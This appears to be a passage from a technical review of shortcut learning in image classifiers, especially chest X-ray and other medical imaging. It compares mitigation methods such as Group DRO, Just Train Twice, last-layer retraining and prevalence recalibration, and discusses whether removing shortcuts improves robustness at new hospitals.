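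Developers can also edit images or make new ones. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes methods that mask the part of an image containing the shortcut, swap cues between images, or generate examples of rare combinations. Masking can remove a hospital's marker from the corner of an X-ray, but there is no region to mask if the cue is the patient's sex. Editing can also leave traces that become a new shortcut, particularly if developers edit images of only one class.

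### Reweighting the examples

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps the data and changes the objective. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss in group *g*. To train networks this way, Sagawa and colleagues give each group an importance q_g and repeat three steps:

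1. Take an example from group *g* and compute its loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale so that the importances of all groups add up to 1.
3. Update the network on this example, with a step proportional to q_g.

Group DRO gives groups with high losses more influence during training, which is an advantage over fixed weights based on rarity. In one language task, the network had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words like "never" were the shortcut. Weighting groups by rarity gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

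Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It can also fail when a network is large enough to fit every training example, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is little left to reduce in the worst one. With standard settings, Group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of celebrity faces, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, it reached 86.7%. The same penalty did not help ordinary training, which reached 37.8%.

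In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a first network's mistakes as a stand-in for the rare groups, so they don't have to label the groups in the training data. They train this network in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. Then they train a second network on the same data, with each of those examples repeated λ times.

The method works because a network that has learned mainly the shortcut will be wrong mainly where the shortcut is wrong. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, put this in a formula. Let ρ be the share of aligned cases in the training data, and ε the share of cases in which the first network departs from the shortcut. The share of misaligned cases among its errors is then

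(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95, as on Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, this is 0.049 / 0.068, or about 72%, although misaligned cases make up only 5% of the data.

Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds imply that only about 45% of the errors were misaligned cases. Most of the others were waterbirds on water, which the network probably got wrong because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Including these waterbirds in the repeated examples was useful, since leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

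The first network must stop training at the right time. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the method can fail if this network overfits, because a network that has memorised the training data makes no informative mistakes. On Waterbirds, between 40 and 60 passes through the data worked well. But Liu and colleagues chose such settings using a validation set with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on celebrity faces. Ordinary training, tuned with group labels, did better on both datasets. Just Train Twice therefore still needs some group labels, though not many. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough, but half that number was too few.

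### Removing the cue from the representation

Reweighting does not restrict which features the network computes. Other methods are designed to remove information about the cue from the network's representation, the list of numbers it computes from each image before classifying it.

In adversarial training, of which domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are the best-known version, two classifiers work from the same representation. One predicts the label, for example a disease, and the other predicts the cue. The part of the network that produces the representation is trained to minimise

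L = L_label − λ · L_cue

while the cue classifier tries to make L_cue as small as it can. A gradient reversal layer lets both happen in one training run. It passes the representation on to the cue classifier unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back, so whatever would help the cue classifier is pushed out of the representation. The method needs a cue label for every training image, and λ sets how much accuracy developers are willing to give up.

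Müller and Berens also tested a more explicit approach, which splits the representation into one part for the label and one for the cue. Training then penalizes statistical dependence between the parts, which they measured in three ways. Distance correlation and mutual information are zero only if the parts are independent. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of the two parts, which makes it a doubtful measure of independence, because two identical parts would score about zero while being completely dependent.

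Penalizing dependence between the codes for the label and the cue causes a problem when the two are correlated in the training data. Perfect codes for disease and sex would then be correlated too, so the penalty would push the model away from them. Balancing the data first removes this conflict, which may be why Müller and Berens got their best results by combining balancing with the penalty.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, derive the minimum error that results from removing a cue completely when the label is more common in one group than in the other. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the model must give a positive result to the same share *r* of each. In a group where a share π has the disease, at least a share |*r* − π| of the predictions must then be wrong, so the error rates of the two groups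 add up to at least the difference in prevalence. In the earlier invented example, where 90% of one group and 10% of the other were ill, the error rates must add up to at least 80 percentage points, for instance 40% in each group.

A weaker requirement, that the distributions match only among people with the same label, avoids this particular problem. When Parikh and colleagues predicted income from census data, the AUROC was 0.89 with ordinary training, 0.79 with complete removal enforced and 0.86 with the weaker requirement. To encourage the weaker kind of match, *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) penalizes the squared distance between the average representations of images with and without the cue, computed separately within each class. This penalty needs little computation, but equal averages do not guarantee that the cue is gone.

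Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known removal methods leave much of the information they target in place. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits partly because the methods had failed to remove this information.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that a network's features are mostly fine and that the network merely combines them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, based this on tests of ordinarily trained bird classifiers. The classifiers could recognise the birds, but the background had too much influence on their predictions. On images with a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

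The method has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equally many examples from every group, using a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

Only the small set needs group labels, and it should consist of images the network has not trained on. Training the new layer takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on celebrity faces, about as much as with Group DRO.

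A new last layer can only raise or lower the influence of existing features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found a case where this is not enough. In a collection of skin photographs, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck next to them and none of the malignant ones did. After retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, while on benign lesions without a patch it fell from 94% to 78%. Some of the units that the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when there was one. The layer cannot keep one half of such a unit and drop the other. (The evidence is a visual inspection of activation maps, which Le and colleagues themselves do not fully trust.)

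This test may also be flawed because Le and colleagues had to paste the patches onto the malignant images, so the retrained network may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. A patch should not make the diagnosis easier in balanced data, but the network was right on 96% of benign and 99% of malignant lesions with a patch, much more often than on lesions without one.

Useful features can also disappear before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore trains the new classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

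### Corrections guided by explanations

Some methods correct a model using explanations of its decisions. These explanations can come from an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one such method, *Right for the Right Reasons*, which adds a penalty to the loss when pixels in an irrelevant region contribute a lot. Someone has to mark those regions, and the penalty helps little when the shortcut covers the same pixels as the object, as with a colour cast over a whole microscope image.

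Concept-based methods look for the cue in the representation instead. Developers take images of a single class, some with the cue and some without, and find the direction *v* in which their representations differ. Using one class matters, because otherwise the direction would also contain the difference between the classes. A method called P-ClArC then moves every representation *a* along *v* until it matches the average image without the cue, *z*:

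h(*a*) = *a* − *v*(*v*·*a*) + *v*(*v*·*z*)

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for a useful feature and one for a watermark, and that *a* = (3, 5) and *z* = (2, 1). If *v* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 1), so the watermark has its normal value and the useful feature is unchanged. But if the direction is estimated wrongly and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.72, 1.96), which loses most of the useful feature and keeps some of the watermark. P-ClArC therefore fails when the cue and the useful features overlap in the representation. It also alters every image, including those that never had the cue.

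RR-ClArC, a gentler variant, trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly its output changes along *v*, rather than editing the representation directly. Developers can apply the penalty to selected classes, which helps when a cue is a shortcut for one class but legitimate evidence for another. Like P-ClArC, RR-ClArC depends on a good estimate of *v*.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses explanations to create new training data. A generative model changes each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the class has really changed. Suppose a classifier distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces but relies on a watermark. The generative model may change the prediction for an unsmiling face to "smiling" by darkening the watermark. The teacher will say that the person still isn't smiling, and the image goes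 into the training set with its original label. The method discards images in which the mouth really changed, because they would mostly add to groups that are already large. Developers then retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

This method can work even when the training data contain no misaligned cases, because the generator produces them. It needs a lot of computation and a generator that makes realistic changes. It is also hard to apply to many classes, because each pair of classes needs its own counterfactuals. Delzer and Bender got their best results with this method in most of their tests, but their teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, which developers with a shortcut problem would not normally have.

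### Recalibrating each group

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the whole network unchanged and correct its scores. They studied the detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and networks tend to detect the drain instead of the disease. This is dangerous because the patients who most need a diagnosis are those not yet treated.

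In the training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without had a drain. If both classes are equally common, 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without a drain. Because ordinary training tends to calibrate scores within each group, it gives patients with a drain higher scores. In data where drains and disease are unrelated, those scores are too high for patients with a drain and too low for patients without one. Kina and Petersen argue that shortcut learning is fundamentally this miscalibration, and that the remedy is to calibrate both groups to the same prevalence.

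Let *r* be a patient's score, π_g the prevalence in the patient's group and π\* the common prevalence. The corrected score is

f(*r*) = (π\*/π_g) · *r* / [(π\*/π_g) · *r* + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π_g)) · (1 − *r*)]

For example, if π\* = 0.5 and the network gives a score of 0.6 to a healthy patient with a drain and 0.4 to an ill patient without one, it wrongly ranks the healthy patient above the ill one.

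| | Healthy, with drain | Ill, without drain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the group (π_g) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Original score (*r*) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First term, (π\*/π_g) · *r* | 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Second term, ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π_g)) · (1 − *r*) | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Corrected score | 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 |

The correction divides the odds of disease by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others. This keeps the order of patients within each group and changes only how patients in one group rank against those in the other. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible correction curve for each group on validation data, weighting ill and healthy patients so that both counted equally.

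A standard image network was tested on CheXpert, separately for aligned cases (ill with a drain, healthy without) and misaligned cases (ill without a drain, healthy with one). A pure drain detector would have an AUROC of 1 on the aligned cases and 0 on the misaligned ones. The standard network came close, with 0.995 and 0.23. Recalibration raised the AUROC on misaligned cases to 0.73 and lowered it on aligned cases to 0.73. Most of the performance lost on aligned cases had probably come from detecting the drain rather than the illness.

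Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty for differences between the groups' average scores, applied separately to ill and healthy patients. On this network, the penalty worked less well than simple recalibration but better than the established methods they compared it with. Recalibrating networks trained with the penalty made them slightly worse, and they do not explain why.

The CheXpert test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. An AUROC of 0.73 from 25 ill and 25 healthy patients has a standard error of about 0.07. The jump from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between methods could be. Another network also produced the drain labels on CheXpert. Its AUROC was 0.84 on 60 images, although Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions.

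The correction can overshoot. With MedSigLIP, a large pretrained medical image model, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on misaligned cases but fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on aligned cases. If the model treated both groups equally, the two values should be similar, so a drain now seems to count as evidence against the disease.

Recalibration also requires knowing at prediction time whether the patient has a drain, because each group has its own correction. The corrected score estimates risk in a hypothetical population where drains and disease are unrelated. In the training population, a patient with a drain and a corrected score of 0.5 still has a 75% chance of disease. This is another case of the conflict between equal error rates and calibration, and developers have to decide which population the score should describe.

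### Learned already, but outweighed

Recalibration and last-layer retraining both suggest that the useful feature is often in the network already. Recalibration is the more striking evidence because it leaves every layer unchanged. After recalibration, the AUROCs on aligned and misaligned cases were both 0.73. If the original scores had carried no information about the disease within each group, the two AUROCs would have added up to 1 under any correction, because raising one group's scores relative to the other's would have helped on one set of cases exactly as much as it hurt on the other. So the original scores did contain some diagnostic information, but the drain had a larger effect on them. Kina and Petersen did not train a network on balanced data for comparison, so it is unclear how much diagnostic skill the shortcut had prevented the network from learning.

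Retraining the last layer does not always recover the feature that the shortcut displaced. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment with joined pictures of digits and vehicles, in which networks had relied only on the digit. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer could not recover the vehicle, but it could recover an easier second feature, such as handwritten 7s and 9s. Recovery apparently requires either a few training images in which the shortcut does not match the label or a useful feature that is not too much harder to learn than the shortcut.

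Pretraining may matter too. The bird classifiers had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and so had learned many features of birds. Delzer and Bender trained small networks from scratch on 800 images, with eight images in each of the rarest groups. In one of their tests, with simple coloured squares, last-layer retraining raised average accuracy across the groups only from 51.1% to 52.1%. Perhaps the networks had not learned the useful feature, or 32 balanced images were too few to teach the last layer to use it.

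A network can still encode the shortcut after its decisions have been corrected, just as it can encode the useful feature while relying on the shortcut. Deng and colleagues took a celebrity-face network trained with Group DRO, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, froze its features and trained a new last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as with features from ordinary training (40.0%). When they added their penalty to Group DRO, worst-group accuracy after the same retraining was 64.1%. So if one team corrects a network and another later adapts it to its own data, the second team can bring the shortcut back without noticing.

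### The need for group labels

The methods differ most in practice in what someone has to know about the cue, and when.

| Method | For the training data | For a smaller separate set | At prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, Group DRO | Group label for every example | Group labels, to choose settings | Nothing |
| Adversarial training, dependence penalties | Cue label for every example | Group labels, to choose settings | Nothing |
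| Just Train Twice | Nothing | Group labels, to choose settings | Nothing |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Nothing | Group labels, to retrain and choose settings | Nothing |
| Penalty on irrelevant regions | Marked regions | Group labels, to choose settings | Nothing |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Cue labels for a representative sample | Group labels, to choose settings | Nothing |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A teacher's judgement of generated images | Nothing beyond the same judgements | Nothing |
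| Recalibration | Nothing | Cue labels, to fit the corrections | Whether the cue is present |

Group labels on a validation set help little if the rare groups are tiny. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the shortcut in their validation data, as it would be in a real hospital, which left two images in each rare group. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so using it to choose settings is close to guesswork.

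Software can supply some of the group labels. Delzer and Bender clustered images by the parts the network relied on, but in four of nine cases the clusters were too poor to use. Garg and colleagues use no group labels. Their method repeatedly sorts the training examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong, trains a separate output for each set, and uses accuracy on the groups it has found to determine when to stop.

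Labelling a cue also requires someone to have noticed it. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, the teacher can recognise whether an altered image still shows the original class without knowing the shortcut beforehand. But this is a lot of work for a human expert. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so even their small datasets of 1,000 images would have required about 4,000 judgements.

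## Does removing shortcuts make a model robust outside its training data?

New data can differ from the training data in several ways, and a model that is robust to one kind of difference may not be robust to another. The link between a known cue and the label may change, as when waterbirds appear on land. The data may come from a new place or population, such as another hospital. Blur or noise may degrade the images, or an attacker may alter them slightly to cause errors.

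Removing shortcuts clearly helps when the link between the shortcut cue and the label changes. It probably also helps when a model is used at a new hospital, but few experiments have tested this directly. Researchers disagree about whether it helps with degraded images, and making a model robust to attacks can conflict with avoiding shortcuts.

### Two failures in hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks that read chest X-rays still work at hospitals they were not trained on. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained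 the same kind of network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and measured its AUROC on new images.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test, but within each hospital it was no better than the network trained there alone. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. Most patients with pneumonia in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and most of the others came from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

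Another network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

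Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. A network could tell scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of these cases that came from each hospital differed between sets.

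| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network trained on balanced data scored lowest at the hospitals that supplied its training data and highest in Indiana. This is fairly direct evidence that removing a hospital shortcut helps at a new hospital, but it is imprecise. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each AUROC there has a margin of error of roughly 0.09. All four comparisons with the balanced network agree in direction, but they rely on the same 39 cases.

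A network can also use a shortcut and still perform comparatively well elsewhere. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana, even though it had learned to exploit the difference between the two hospitals. Perhaps the larger and more varied training set compensated for the shortcut, but the small number of cases makes this uncertain too.

A more extreme example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams built training sets by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this design by combining 408 images of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with NIH images of patients without the disease. Any systematic difference between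 the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset also showed a large drop. This was surprising because the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, although they came from different collections and periods.

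DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause. Some infected patients in Spain may have had no visible signs of the disease, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested a suspected cue directly by swapping the left/right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the image without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the other. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap on the image without the disease, and none did on the other. This was only one pair of images, but maps of the most influential pixels often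 highlighted the markers in other images too.

A model can perform worse on new data for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024). Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a period ending almost a year later. Changes in the patients, the disease or the equipment could all have contributed.

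### When a known cue stops matching the label

Most research on shortcut removal uses tests in which one known cue stops matching the label. On the two most common ones, Waterbirds and celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy has been high for years. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, compare their own method, CHORD, with earlier ones:

| Method | Year | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Celebrity faces, worst group |
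|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | 2019 | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 2021 | Validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 2022 | Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| CHORD | 2026 | None | 93.1% | 89.1% |

The older scores show that accuracy has improved little since 2019, but developers now need fewer labels. CHORD compares how several pretrained networks represent the same validation images, looks for images that resemble the wrong class, and gives them more weight when it retrains the last layer. The creators of Waterbirds balanced the backgrounds in its validation images, so even without group labels, these images include many more misaligned examples than the training data does.

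Raising worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy. CHORD lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 95.5% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 90.8% on celebrity faces. On CheXpert chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%. The corrected model would make nearly twice as many mistakes on patients like those in the test set, though a hospital may still prefer it because it is more accurate for patients in the worst group.

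Müller and Berens tested what happens when the link between the cue and the label disappears or reverses. In one task, networks detected fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and the cue was the patient's sex. In the other, they detected drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, and the cue was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. In one test set it was unrelated to the label, and in another it matched the wrong label 95% of the time. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods.

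| Method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, no link | Eye scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Balancing the data | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal of the cue | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance-correlation penalty and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
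| Mutual-information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When the link was reversed, the ordinary network did slightly worse than chance on the X-rays, while the best methods lost very little performance. Balancing the data worked almost as well as any of the more elaborate methods, and took two minutes of training on the X-rays, compared with 52 for the mutual-information penalty. On the eye scans, adding the distance-correlation penalty to balancing seemed to help more, although the results for balancing alone varied a lot between training runs.

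The gains depended on how strongly the cue was linked to the label in training. On the eye scans, the methods made little difference until the cue matched the label in about 90% of cases. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. Studies that use very strong correlations can therefore overstate what a developer would gain with weaker ones. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by citing the COVID-19 datasets, where the link was almost perfect.

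Delzer and Bender made the problem much harder by combining strong correlations with very little data. They ran nine tests with five kinds of images:

- Synthetic squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background.
- Smiling and unsmiling faces, where the cue was the opacity of a watermark.
- Blond and other hair, where the cue was gender.
- Tissue with and without breast cancer, where the cue was the colour cast of images from two hospitals.
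- Ovarian follicles at two stages of development, where the cue was size.

Every dataset except the follicle images had two versions. In the first, the cue matched the label in 98% of cases in both classes. In the second, the cue was present in half the cases in one class and almost none in the other. Ordinary validation did not reveal the resulting shortcuts. On the first version of the tissue images, the uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly but only 55.3% of a balanced test set, where guessing would score 50%.

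The next table shows the results averaged over the tests. The last two columns cover the five tests in which Delzer and Bender could also infer group labels with software.

| Method | Mean accuracy across groups, nine tests | Worst-group accuracy, nine tests | Mean accuracy across groups, five tests, true labels | Same five tests, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
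| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% (uses no group labels) |

Every method helped on average, but none came close to the roughly 90% worst-group accuracy seen on the standard tests. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was best in six of the nine tests. It was also the only method that clearly helped when the cue was gender, raising mean accuracy across groups from 76.2% to 87.2% in one version. But on one version of the tissue images, its mean accuracy stayed at 75.4% and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging the altered tissue images takes expert knowledge.

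Some caution is needed with this ranking because Bender helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, which also had the advantage of the unbiased teacher mentioned earlier. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage in eight of the nine tests, where Delzer and Bender had to retrain the last layer on 32 images that the network had already trained on. The network usually classified these perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, where they had 372 images that the network had not memorised, Deep Feature Reweighting came second, with 82.7%.

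Inferring the group labels made most results worse. The averages understate the problem because they exclude the four tests in which the inferred labels were unusable. In the remaining tests, the labels for rare groups were sometimes poor. In one inferred group of face images, only 20% had the correct cue label.

Having so few rare cases in the validation data caused at least as much trouble. With inferred labels, RR-ClArC reached only 57.0% on the faces, compared with 68.7% with true labels. One of the 20 candidate models with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, but the validation data were not enough to identify it. On the follicles, choosing a model this way was little better than choosing at random, and the selected model did worse than the uncorrected network (68.8% against 72.5%). Methods with fewer settings, such as Group DRO,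 were less affected because they gave fewer chances to pick a model that was right on the rare images by luck.

### Why a new hospital is a harder test

In both of these 2026 comparisons, the training and test images came from the same collections. Even the tissue images came from two hospitals that were both in the training data. The results show that a model can stop relying on a known cue, but not how well it would work at a third hospital.

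More can change at a new hospital than the link between one cue and the label. The patients may be less ill, the scanners may produce different images, and doctors may apply the diagnosis differently. The three sources that Zech and colleagues used differed in all these ways. Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Balancing the data removes the hospital as a cue, but the labels would still be based on different definitions of pneumonia.

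Some removal methods also stop working when the source of the data perfectly predicts the label, as in the COVID-19 datasets. DeGrave and colleagues note that a common way to prepare a network for new hospitals is to make its representation the same for every source. If all the ill patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, this also removes the difference between ill and healthy, so developers need different data. According to Müller and Berens, the 2021 journal version of the COVID-19 study showed that carefully chosen training data without such confounding can improve performance elsewhere, even if there is less of it.

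Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they had not been trained on. Differences in how patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned also appeared in both of their datasets. A network that uses such cues can pass an external test without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, although they did not measure this share directly.

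Removing a cue that works at both the training hospital and the external one would lower the external score, even if it made the model more useful. Zech and colleagues make a similar point about routine medical practice. A pneumonia model might learn that doctors use portable scanners for sicker patients. This may be true almost everywhere, so the model could generalise well and still give doctors little new information. External performance is therefore an imperfect measure of whether developers have removed a shortcut.

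### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

The standard tests contain one known cue, while real images usually contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made a dataset of city cars and country cars in which both the background and an object beside the car usually matched the type of car. When they gave existing methods labels for only one of these cues, the networks relied less on that cue but more on the other.

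Removing one shortcut can make a model wrong where it was previously right, as an invented example shows. Suppose the background and a nearby object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently. Each cue then adds ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 to the log-odds of the right answer when it matches the car, and subtracts 2.9 when it doesn't. Suppose also that the car's shape adds 2, and that the model is right when the total is positive. If a country car stands in front of fields but next to a fire hydrant, the total is 2.9 − 2.9 + 2 = 2, and the model is right. If developers remove the background cue, the total falls to −2.9 + 2 = −0.9, and the model is wrong.

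In this example, the model gives the hydrant no more weight than before. It makes a new mistake because the background no longer cancels out the hydrant's misleading effect. In a real network, the weight on the remaining cue can also grow during training, since relying on it more is another easy way to reduce the error. A team that measured only the model's reliance on backgrounds would see an improvement in both cases.

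Zhiheng Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons carry a watermark. It affected nearly every modern vision model they tested. Müller and Berens warn of the same problem in medical images, where a network may have several redundant shortcuts and switch to another when developers remove one.

Li and colleagues' experiments with their CHORD method, which tested emotion recognition from recordings of actors, partly test whether this always happens. They measured worst-group accuracy for groups defined by sex, race, two divisions by age, and the combination of sex and race. CHORD improved it for all five definitions, from an average of 59.6% to 67.0%, without using any of these labels. Correcting a model for one set of groups therefore need not harm the others. But groups of speakers are not the same as separate shortcuts, and the experiment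 did not measure which cues the networks used.

In the same experiment, Group DRO with race labels lowered worst-group accuracy by sex from 62.0% to 55.6% and by race from 61.5% to 57.9%. The drop by sex looks like a shift from one shortcut to another, but poor training could explain both drops, because Li and colleagues had not tuned the settings for Group DRO.

### Blur, noise and the dispute over shape

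Blur and noise are a different kind of change, because they may not affect which cues go with which labels. We can expect removing shortcuts to help here only if we also assume that the intended features survive corruption better than the shortcuts do.

Removing a shortcut seemed to make models more robust in the case of shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a standard network chose one of the two, it chose the shape 22% of the time, compared with 96% for people. They then used software to repaint the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. A network trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time.

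Adding the repainted images to the ordinary training data also made networks more robust to 15 kinds of corruption. Their mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where an older network scores 100 and lower is better. This suggested that attention to shape had made the networks more robust.

But repainting both makes networks use shape and exposes them to far more varied images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* by training networks on different combinations of natural images, repainted images and images that emphasised edges. They found no clear relationship between how much a network used shape and how well it handled corrupted images. The variety of styles accounted for the improved robustness, and the preference for shape was a by-product.

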